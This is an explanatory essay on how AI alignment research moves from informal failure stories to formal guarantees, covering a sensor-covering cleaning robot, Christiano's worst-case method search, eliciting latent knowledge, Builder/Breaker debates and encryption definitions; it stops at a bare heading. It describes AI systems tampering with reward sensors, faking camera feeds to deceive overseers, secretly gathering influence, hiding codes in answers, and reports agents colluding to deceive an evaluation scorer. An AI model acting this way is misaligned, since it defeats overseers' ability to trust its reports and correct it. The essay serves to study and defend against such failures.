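# From plausible failure stories to formal guarantees in AI alignment

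## Failure stories, guarantees and how they relate

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act in accordance with human values, intentions and goals. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, uses that wording for superintelligent systems, but it also fits weaker ones. Anyone who proposes a method for training or controlling an AI system has to argue that it works. Critics usually respond with a failure story, which describes steps by which the method leads to a bad outcome. The strongest reply is a guarantee, a theorem stating that if listed assumptions hold, harm is impossible or stays below a stated amount.

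### A story about a cleaning robot

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean its office. The robot learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The designers cannot measure cleanliness directly, so they mount a dirt sensor on the robot and give it reward whenever the sensor shows a clean floor. During training, a cloth falls over the sensor. The reading drops to zero, the reward jumps to its maximum, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it did just before. Some weeks later, the robot starts every shift by draping a cloth over its sensor and then reports that the office is clean, so nobody at the company knows that the floor is filthy.

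*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a similar robot as an example throughout its list of research problems. That robot might disable its own vision, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would point out new messes.

A failure story has to describe the steps that lead to harm and the harm itself. "The robot might behave oddly in a new building" is a reason for worry, and it becomes a failure story once someone adds what the robot learned, what is different about the building, and who gets hurt.

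A story is plausible if someone can fill in its details without contradicting anything known about the world. For the robot's story, those details include whether the arm can reach the sensor and whether a cloth lowers or raises the reading. If the sensor sits in a sealed housing that the arm cannot open, the story's teller must repair it or drop it. A plausible story need not be probable, but the robot's story does resemble real failures. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

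Under the worst-case standard, a method must work in every plausible situation, however unlikely, so even an improbable failure story counts against it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for something close to this. Mainstream AI research optimises average performance, whereas alignment has to bound the worst outcomes, so the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%. Adversaries are one reason to focus on the worst case. *Beyond the Black Box* describes theoretical work implying that training which weakens a bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety against people who write prompts to bring it out. The robot illustrates another reason. A cloth lands on a sensor by accident perhaps once a year, but a system that learns from reward can learn to make this happen every day.

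The standard may be impossible to meet, and it rules out methods that would have worked in the real world.

### One method, every situation

Written out, the claim that alignment researchers would like to establish has two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every":

∃ method m, ∀ situation s in S: m is safe in s.

Here S is a stated class of situations, such as all offices with a flat floor and a working power supply. A robot that never leaves its cupboard is safe in every situation, so researchers also ask that the method be competitive, meaning that it uses only slightly more resources and performs only slightly worse than the unsafe alternative.

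The quantifiers are easy to get wrong. *Theory*, a set of University of Washington course notes on automated reasoning, gives an example. A student wants a constant c such that c·x = x + x for every whole number x, and asks a solver for values of c and x that satisfy the equation. The solver returns c = 0 and x = 0. This c works for that x but not for every x, because the student let the solver choose x as well. A demonstration in which the robot cleans one showroom well has the same defect, since it shows only that some method is safe in some situation.

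Swapping the order of the quantifiers also weakens the claim. "For every office there is a safe robot" allows the designers to choose a different design for each office after inspecting it. The original claim requires them to commit to one method before they know which situation it will be used in.

The form of the claim also determines what a failure story can show. A critic can refute "m is safe in every situation in S" with a single situation in S where m is unsafe, but this rules out only m. Refuting the whole claim requires an impossibility theorem showing that every possible method fails in some situation in S, which is much harder to prove.

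### The counterexample-guided loop

Programming-language researchers meet the same pair of quantifiers when they want a computer to write a program that behaves correctly on every input. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a system in which a programmer writes part of a program and leaves holes in it for the computer to fill. The system uses a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

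1. Propose a candidate that works on every input in a short list.
2. Search for an input on which the candidate fails.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If it finds none, stop.

On the equation above, the loop takes two rounds. The list starts empty, so the first candidate can be anything, say c = 0. The search finds that x = 1 breaks it, since 0·1 is 0 and 1 + 1 is 2. The next candidate must work for x = 1, so c must be 2, and no further counterexample exists. The proposing step only had to check candidates against a finite list, rather than all whole numbers.

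The loop can be quick. In one of Solar-Lezama's tests, on the AES encryption cipher, it worked out more than 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants after trying only 600 candidates. It is this fast only when each counterexample eliminates a large share of the remaining candidates. When each input gives information about only one hole, as in a lookup table for addition, the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs. If the set of candidates is unbounded, the loop may never stop.

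The alignment researcher Paul Christiano runs a loop of this kind by hand, with alignment methods as the candidates and failure stories as the counterexamples. For the cleaning robot, the loop might begin with the story about the cloth. The designers respond by sealing the sensor behind glass, and a critic points out that the robot could sweep dirt under the rug, where the sensor cannot detect it. A good failure story, like a good counterexample, eliminates other designs besides the one it was raised against. The story about the cloth counts against every design that rewards a reading the robot can alter.

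The search in step 2 determines what we can conclude when the loop stops. Solar-Lezama's checker covers every input up to a chosen size, so if it finds no counterexample, none exists up to that size, though larger inputs may still contain one. A person who thinks hard for a month without finding a failure story hasn't checked every case in this way. The design may be sound, or the person may have failed to imagine how it could fail.

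Random testing supports only a limited claim about safety. If engineers test the robot in 3,000 independently drawn situations and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand situations drawn the same way, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. They have learned almost nothing about the worst situation, or about situations that the robot itself brings about. In *BP*, a paper on the value of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) make a similar point about fuzzing, the practice of running software on random inputs. Fuzzing rules out failures only if the software never enters a state that the tests missed, and they consider the chance of that vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

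A proof covers every case. The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* charts a wide gap, up to April 2026, between how often AI-written code passed tests and how often it came with a proof of correctness. The gap overstates the number of bugs, since code without a proof may still be correct. A failed search for a counterexample, or for a proof, leaves open whether a system is safe.

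### What a guarantee contains

A toy theorem for the robot shows the parts. Assume that:

1. nothing blocks or alters the dirt sensor;
2. the reading of an unblocked sensor is within one percentage point of the true share of floor that is dirty;
3. the robot declares the office clean only when the reading is 2% or lower.

Then, whenever the robot declares the office clean, at most 3% of the floor is dirty, because the reading is at most 2% and the true share is at most one percentage point higher than the reading.

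This guarantee has four parts: a particular harm (declaring a dirty floor clean), a class of situations (any office, of any size or layout), three assumptions, and a numerical bound of 3%. Changing any one of the four produces a different guarantee. Each assumption also narrows the class of situations in which the conclusion holds, but it is useful to list assumptions and situations separately because people check them in different ways.

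Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer cannot, in general, do without the assumptions about the sensor. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" turns the first into the second. They measure a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy would. If the corruption function can be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

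The argument needs only two imaginary worlds. Let each of t steps bring a true reward between 0 and 1. In the first world the sensor is accurate. In the second, the true reward is 1 minus the reading, so spotless-looking floors are filthy. The robot receives identical readings in both worlds and therefore behaves identically. If it collects a total of G in the first, it collects t − G in the second. Write M and m for the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The best possible total in the second is then t − m, and the two regrets are:

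- first world: M − G
- second world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, so we get the theorem by choosing the first world to make that regret as large as possible.

Making the robot more intelligent does not help, because nothing it observes distinguishes the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume limited corruption, meaning that designers have made certain states, such as those in the laboratory, safe from corruption, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. All their positive results depend on this assumption. They also show that, even under this and further simplifying assumptions, some natural learning agents can still do almost as badly as possible.

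### How a proof sorts stories

Suppose a theorem proves that assumptions 1 to n together rule out harm H. Then if H happens, at least one of the assumptions was false. Every failure story that ends in H must therefore violate at least one assumption, and a critic can sort such stories by which assumptions they violate.

| Story about the robot | How it ends | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|
| It drapes a cloth over the sensor | Dirty floor declared clean | 1 |
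| Someone spills clear syrup, which the sensor cannot detect | Dirty floor declared clean | 2 |
| A software fault triggers the declaration after an hour, whatever the reading | Dirty floor declared clean | 3 |
| It cleans faster by knocking a vase out of its way | Clean floor, broken vase | None |
| It never declares the office clean and blocks the corridor all night | Blocked corridor | None |

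The first three stories can happen despite the theorem because they break one of its assumptions, and the last two because it does not cover the harm they end in. The vase example comes from Amodei and colleagues, who point out that an objective concerned with one aspect of the environment may place no value on any of the others. A theorem about one aspect may likewise guarantee nothing about the rest.

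The converse of the rule does not hold, because a broken assumption makes the harm possible but not certain. For example, a cloth may cover the sensor on a day when the floor is clean anyway. The rule also changes slightly when a theorem limits the probability of a harm. If the limit is one in a thousand, every assumption may hold in a story that still ends in the harm, provided that the combined probability of all such stories is at most one in a thousand.

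Sorting the original story does not resolve it. The cloth is now a question about assumption 1 instead of a debate about robots in general, which is progress only if assumption 1 is easier to check than the conclusion was. Here it is, because an engineer can inspect a sealed housing. If the assumption had been "the robot never misleads its owners", the proof would have been just as valid but nearly worthless. Murray and van Oorschot warn of a similar problem in computer security, where an author can make a proof succeed simply by assuming a weaker attacker.

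Software verification offers a full-scale example in seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its code does what its specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong, including faulty hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one family of processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers consider this list an advantage because a reviewer can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier statement of the same idea, that a formal guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on the assumptions.

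Attackers can read the list of assumptions too. In a row-hammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. As Murray and van Oorschot explain, security proofs had assumed that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack makes the computer insecure even though the proof is still valid. The seL4 kernel had a less dramatic failure of the same type. Its developers proved a theorem about information leaks in 2012 and noted that it might miss channels absent from their model of the hardware. Within a month, a colleague found such a channel. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could in principle signal to another.

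Both failures broke an assumption that the theorem left unstated, that the mathematical model describes the real machine. Every application of a theorem to the world depends on this assumption. Definitions can also fail to match what their author meant. seL4's developers write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a proof that a translation between programming languages preserves a program's meaning, which is of little use if it assumes that every program finishes running. For the robot, a careless author might define "dirty" as "the sensor reading is high", and the theorem would then hold even with the cloth in place.

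The eight cases that follow are Christiano's informal search, encryption, and six attempts in alignment to replace or sharpen a failure story with mathematics. Those six concern power-seeking, irreversible mistakes, deceptive hypotheses in imitation learning, misleading arguments in AI debate, rare failures hidden in a network, and proofs based on a model of the world. The cases range from an argument made entirely in words to proofs about physical systems, and each starts from a story specific enough to compare with any mathematics that followed.

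## Paul Christiano's search for an alignment method with no plausible failure story

In 2021 Paul Christiano published an account of how he looks for alignment methods. He had previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and was now at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. He most wants to avoid egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives its overseers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this rely on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. He therefore adopts the worst-case standard and discards a method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is not competitive.

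Christiano thinks that requiring a method to have no plausible failure story can make the work easier. Thinking of one failure story usually takes less time than measuring how a method behaves in practice. He can also do much of his thinking about simple, extreme cases, because the method has to work in those too. And he would have checked any method that met the standard against a wide range of imagined futures, which helps when nobody knows what advanced AI will look like.

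### Human feedback and the faked camera image

Christiano starts from a simple design in which an AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its engineers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and a second model learns to predict the scores. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video would score highest. Christiano calls this the unaligned benchmark, because a safe method has to compete with it.

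His failure story runs as follows:

1. The predictive model comes to understand the world better than the people who score its videos.
2. Some plans acquire influence in ways that the model predicts correctly but that people cannot see or understand.
3. With enough influence, the AI can take over the cameras and show a false scene.
4. The false scene can look better than any real future, so the search picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to stage it.

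The cleaning robot learned to cover its sensor only after an accident with a cloth, but in this case the search can find the trick by prediction alone.

Christiano considers this outcome likely eventually but far from certain. He still finds the story plausible, so the method fails his standard. He tests that judgment by adding detail. In his example, a company asks the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI chooses configuration settings with security holes that no employee can recognise, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

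*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together for days to deceive the program that scored their evaluation. This resembles the corrupted benchmarks more than the pursuit of influence. Shortly before the incident, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

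### Iterated amplification and inaccessible information

The natural fix is to help the people who score the plans. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Engineers then train a new AI to reproduce the answers that the person and assistants reach together, and the new AI assists in the next round. If this works, the assistants can point out consequences of a plan that the person missed. Christiano's next failure story applies to all methods that rely on AI help, including debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge.

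1. The AI learns to predict videos by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In effect, the procedure searches through a vast number of possible models of the physical world and keeps a good one.
2. That model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can replace them.
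3. The search took far more computation than the AI can perform while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the network to store. Nobody can divide the search into pieces and hand them to assistants.
4. If the overseers refuse to use the model, their AI is no longer competitive. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which off-screen computers eventually take over the cameras, and the assistants have no means of finding this out.

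Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that a model may have but engineers cannot directly check. In his example, a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next may represent her thoughts in detail. Engineers can check its predictions against her words, but they have no similar way to check its answer to the question "What is Alice thinking?"

Without the competitiveness requirement, the overseers could decline to use any model they did not understand, and the failure story would stop at step 4.

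### Imitative generalization and the low-level world model

Another possible repair is to search only among models that people can understand. In imitative generalization, people receive a candidate description of how the world works, judge how plausible it is, and use it to predict the same videos that the AI would have predicted. The search looks for the description z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(videos | z)

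P(z) is how plausible people find the description z, and P(videos | z) is the probability they assign to the recorded videos when they rely on z. People could then use the winning description to predict the videos and to work out whether anyone has tampered with the cameras.

In Christiano's failure story for this method, the best description of the world, z, concerns atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that make up people, and it predicts the video by reading the recorded bits directly out of a simulated computer. People could add a statement h about which arrangements of atoms count as a person, but they cannot be certain that h is correct, so P(z and h) is lower than P(z). Adding h does not improve their predictions of the video, because z already predicts every bit. If they give h a probability of one half, adding it therefore lowers the score by log 2. The search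 leaves h out, and people get excellent predictions but cannot tell whether anyone is hurt.

Christiano found this story inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and no computer can run a detailed low-level simulation of physics that includes itself.

The contradiction ruled out an AI that describes everything in terms of atoms, but the problem remained because the scoring rule gives no credit for translation. An AI must describe at least some parts of the world in rough, high-level terms, but those terms could still be lower-level than human ones, or alien and simpler. Adding a statement that translates them into human terms would again make the description less plausible without improving its predictions. Christiano concluded that this version of the failure story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

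Christiano accepts that his failure stories get odder as he makes them more concrete. He drops a story when it contradicts an assumption about reality that a method could reasonably rely on, and then wants to state that assumption explicitly. One candidate is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain influence, people with aligned AIs can do as well. If every method still seems bound to fail, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count that as a second kind of success, since it would show which extra assumptions any working method needs.

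### The diamond in the vault

Later that year, ARC took up the problem of alien concepts as a research topic of its own. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's sensors and machines as the unaligned benchmark does. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

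The predictor could not have forecast the faked image unless its internal state reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They want to attach a "reporter", an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject every plan that involves tampering, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

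The obvious approach is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. To test this, suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's variables record what is at each point in space. The people have a variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

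- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It looks through the points inside the vault, finds no diamond, and answers "no".
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the forecast video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers "yes".

In the training examples people know what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when a plan fools people, which is when people need an honest reporter. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, training favors the human simulator, because it can reproduce their mistakes and get a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers don't match the labels on that 1%.

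Christiano gave a cruder version of the story on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in which the future is terrible but an AI has built a nice village in front of the camera and keeps the camera pointed at it. He also explained why alien concepts make this outcome more likely. A system that models the world as atoms can easily plan for a room with as few atoms as possible. If its operators instead ask for happy people, it may make happy people appear on camera, because it already predicts what the camera will record.

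### Builder and Breaker

Christiano and colleagues present their search as a game between a Builder, who proposes training strategies, and a Breaker, who looks for failure stories. The Breaker responds to each strategy with a test case. The Builder says which reporter should emerge in that case, and the Breaker describes a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The Builder can object that the scenario is implausible and ask for more detail until a contradiction appears. One person can play both roles.

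To win a round, the Breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it "knows" the right answer. The players have no formal definition of knowledge, so they rely on clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts the effects of a theft but reports that no theft took place.

The Builder begins by changing the training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it. The Breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100. This reporter passes training but then misses an attack based on a fact about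 transistors that no person knows.

So the Builder gives the operator AI assistants that do science and explain their findings. The Breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. AlphaFold, for example, is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a future version that can also explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources. A competitive method can't use that much more, so the predictor can still exploit facts that nobody has explained to the operator. If the Builder tries to close this gap with imitative generalization, the problem of alien concepts returns.

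Better data does not seem to be enough, so the Builder tries to influence which reporter training selects when both fit the data. Training can minimise the reporter's errors plus a penalty for some suspicious feature. If both reporters make the same number of errors, training selects the one with the lower penalty.

| Feature that the Builder penalises | Why the penalty should favor the direct translator | The Breaker's reply |
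|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translator needs definitions of human concepts, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The human model has a fixed size, but translation can become more complex as the predictor grows |
| Computation time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what people would conclude may be quick in every training example |
| Reliance on late stages of the forecast | A translator can stop once the theft is clear, whereas a simulator waits for the finished video | A thief may fake the camera feed before deciding whether to steal, which settles what people will believe before it settles what is true |
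| Ability to work with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | A simulator's answers may show odd patterns when people compare many cases | A simulator can choose answers that pass every check people are able to apply |

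Suppose the human simulator has complexity s and the direct translator has complexity t(n) for a predictor of size n. If t(n) grows without limit while s stays fixed, then t(n) exceeds s for every large enough predictor, and a complexity penalty favors the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

The replies vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set on which the direct translator has a decisive speed advantage, and they call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight.

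### What became of the proposals

ARC then invited the public to play the Builder. People sent in 197 proposals, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC found a new counterexample to each family of winning ideas, so none of the winners solved the problem in the worst case.

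One winner proposed that the reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond, and do this faster on each attempt until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report a theft every time until that last attempt, and then abruptly report that the diamond is safe. A direct translator would give much the same answer throughout. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" makes a tiny change to its internal state but reverses the meaning.

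Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a weak predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. But a predictor may at some point acquire an entirely new way of making forecasts. Even if the new way has little influence at first, the reporter needs a new component to handle it, and a human simulator may be simpler to add than a direct translator.

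The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Some proposals prevented this. To show that they could still fail, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that the reporter could instead hide the code in answers about things the camera footage doesn't settle, which the center regarded as a substantive extra assumption about the world. These proposals still fail under the worst-case standard, but in a narrower set of situations.

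Christiano was already pursuing a different idea at ARC, which was to make training depend on why a model's answers were consistent. He told Filan that simple penalties and consistency checks were not good enough. ARC's interest in explaining this consistency later led it to study the mathematics of estimating rare failures.

### The odds of success

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of egregious misalignment at 25–50%. For eliciting latent knowledge alone, he and his colleagues report that he sees about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

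He admits that such numbers rest largely on intuition. Ten years earlier, the problem had seemed much harder to him. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, it is surprisingly common for researchers either to solve a problem or to learn why they can't, and he hopes worst-case alignment is similar. Modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then worked at scale. Finally, he feels that if a program is searching for ingenious ways to kill its author, the author must have made an avoidable mistake.

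One critic objected that misalignment is the default result, since nobody can yet describe how to build a powerful AI without it. Christiano compared misalignment to insecure software, saying that both are common but come from avoidable mistakes. He had no such intuition about physical engineering, where he would wonder why it should be possible to design a bridge that stands in the worst case.

The contest's 197 failed entries are some evidence against his optimism, but less than they would be if they had been independent attempts. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

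Christiano does not expect a literal proof of safety, even if his search succeeds. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and some years of people trying and failing to find a plausible failure story. Experiments could still reveal something everyone had missed. He also gives roughly even odds that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work will matter, so he wants theoretical and empirical research to proceed in parallel.

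### How much caution is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, asked Christiano where his method falls among five standards of caution:

1. **Naive alignment**: someone can tell a story about how the method works.
2. **Typical-case alignment**: after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment**: after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
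4. **Ordinary paranoia**: after a hard search, nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset**: as in ordinary paranoia, and someone can also write out an argument for safety from concrete premises, each very likely to be true.

Kokotajlo guessed that Christiano worked at the worst-case level. He also noted that the level depends on how strictly one reads "plausible". A loose reading moves the method towards paranoia, and a strict reading moves it towards typical-case alignment.

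Christiano saw no firm line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. As a method improves, its most plausible failure should become less plausible, until it is obviously absurd. He described the security mindset as a more distant stopping point. After a long search without a failure story, researchers can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that none exists. The further they go, the more he expected experiments to replace theory.

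Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that Christiano would ever find a method with no plausible failure story. Because designers cannot consider every circumstance, a critic can say of any method that the AI learned a rule that works in every circumstance they considered, then failed when a different one arose. Shah could not see why this story did not meet Christiano's definition of plausible.

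Christiano answered that this objection is only the start of a failure story. The critic must also explain what the AI learned and why that would lead it to kill people in the new circumstance. Christiano would start by describing a model that behaves well on the training data and dangerously elsewhere. Then he would look for flaws in his own story, perhaps by showing that training would more readily produce some other model. After a few rounds, he either finds a contradiction or becomes persuaded that the remaining details could be filled in.

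Christiano conceded that deciding when to stop adding detail to a failure story takes discretion, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions. This is a weakness, because two careful researchers could disagree about whether a method has failed and have no agreed test to settle it. The game about the vault leaves less room for this disagreement, since the Breaker must describe a particular bad reporter and explain why training would select it.

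### From rough objections to precise ones

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, offers a version of the game that does not require the worst-case standard. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he treats the players as partners who guard against different errors, the Builder against dismissing a good plan and the Breaker against accepting a bad one. Their aim is an argument for safety that he calls a robust plan, which has five marks:

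- It states its assumptions clearly.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- It makes as few assumptions as possible.
- Each step of the reasoning is sound.
- It ends in a meaningful guarantee of safety.

Christiano told Filan that he would rather make assumptions about the environment than about the algorithm. If researchers assume that part of an algorithm works well, they tend to push the hardest part of the problem into that assumption.

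The Breaker in Demski's game can attack an assumption by showing that it is less likely than it looked, or attack the reasoning by describing a case where every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad. Both players can argue from probabilities. Suppose a plan needs at least one of ten coin tosses to come up heads, and the Breaker points out that they might all come up tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when a failure would be catastrophic. If the plan used billions of coins instead, the Builder could state the assumption that at least one will come up heads and continue.

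Alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the game leads researchers away from promising simple methods. For example, a Builder might propose taking an AI that has learned by imitating people and rewarding it for approaching diamonds. A Breaker warns that it might learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The Builder then abandons ordinary reward training for something far more complicated, and adds further complications to answer the next objection. Turner thought the simple method might work, because an AI trained by imitation may at first have a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. He wanted researchers to use experiments to find out which conditions determine what the AI learns.

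Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument or to run the experiment, and that a counterexample should lower a proposal's priority without ruling it out forever. Turner then accepted that his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about what experiments can show. Demski doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to far more capable ones, and he thought a large enough network might contain the beginnings of a reward-seeker before training starts.

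Turner's objection is stronger against the worst-case standard than against Demski's version. Christiano has to reject or repair a simple method if it fails in one plausible but unlikely situation, whereas Demski can ask how unlikely the situation is and whether an experiment would help.

Demski also says that plans and objections should be informal early in the game and become formal later. A fussy technical objection is then an encouraging sign, because it suggests that the Breaker found nothing wrong with the plan in outline. Most of Christiano's examples belong to the early game. He points to cryptography as a field that also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

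## Encryption: how stories about attackers became definitions and proofs

Christiano cites cryptography because cryptographers gradually replaced informal stories about attackers with precise definitions. A single proof could then cover every attacker of a stated kind, including those nobody had imagined. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, uses the same analogy for her mathematical work. Cryptographers still return to informal stories when they need a new definition.

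### When a hard-to-reverse function is not enough

In public-key encryption, a user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt them. Early designs used a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without secret information. In RSA, the best-known example, the sender encrypts a message m by raising it to a published power s and taking the remainder after dividing by n, a product of two large primes.

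*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes ways such a design could still leak secrets. A function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences. An attacker might also learn part of a message without decrypting all of it. For example, two people can't play a fair game of poker by telephone if the encryption reveals the color of each card. The computer scientist Richard Lipton had already found a one-bit leak in a real proposal for playing poker this way.

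A yes/no vote shows the problem, even with very small numbers. Suppose a town publishes the key n = 55 and s = 3, and voters write "yes" as 2 and "no" as 4. A yes vote is encrypted as 2³ = 8. A no vote becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. An eavesdropper who sees a 9 can encrypt both possible answers with the published key and find that the vote was "no". Larger primes do not prevent this attack, because the encryption is deterministic, which means the same message always produces the same encrypted text, or ciphertext.

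### Semantic security as a game

Goldwasser and Micali call encryption semantically secure if a ciphertext gives an eavesdropper no useful help in learning about the message. If 70% of a town votes yes, anyone can guess a vote correctly 70% of the time by guessing yes. Semantic security requires that seeing the encrypted vote does not noticeably improve those odds, and the same applies to guessing every other fact about the message.

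This definition is awkward to work with because it mentions every possible fact. Goldwasser and Micali therefore also define a simpler game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length.
3. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message the referee chose.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage:

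advantage = |Pr(correct guess) − ½|

The eavesdropper in the town always guesses correctly, which gives an advantage of ½, the largest possible. An eavesdropper can win the game in the same way against any deterministic public-key scheme.

An encryption scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the attacker's computing effort grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length k, such as k³. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction as k grows. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme secure in this game is also semantically secure.

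The definition has the form "one method, every situation", where the method is an encryption scheme and the situations are attackers. The scheme must be secure against every attacker who stays within a set amount of computation, whatever strategy the attacker uses.

### Encrypting with coin tosses

To pass this test, Goldwasser and Micali make encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Their scheme uses squares modulo n, the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by n. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of n can recognise these squares quickly. Someone without the factors can still identify some non-squares with a quick check, so the scheme uses only numbers that this check cannot classify.

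Suppose the town now publishes n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and the non-square 6. A voter picks a random x that shares no factor with 77. To vote "no", the voter sends the remainder of x² after division by 77. To vote "yes", the voter sends the remainder of 6x².

| Random x | Ciphertext for "no" | Ciphertext for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 73 |
| 10 | 23 | 61 |

The town decrypts each ciphertext by dividing it by the secret factor 7 and checking the remainder. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4, the squares modulo 7, means "no", and 3, 5 or 6 means "yes". The eavesdropper can still encrypt both answers, but each has 15 possible ciphertexts, so a match with the intercepted one is unlikely. With primes hundreds of digits long, a match practically never happens. The drawback is that each bit of the message becomes a number about as long as n.

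### Proof by reduction

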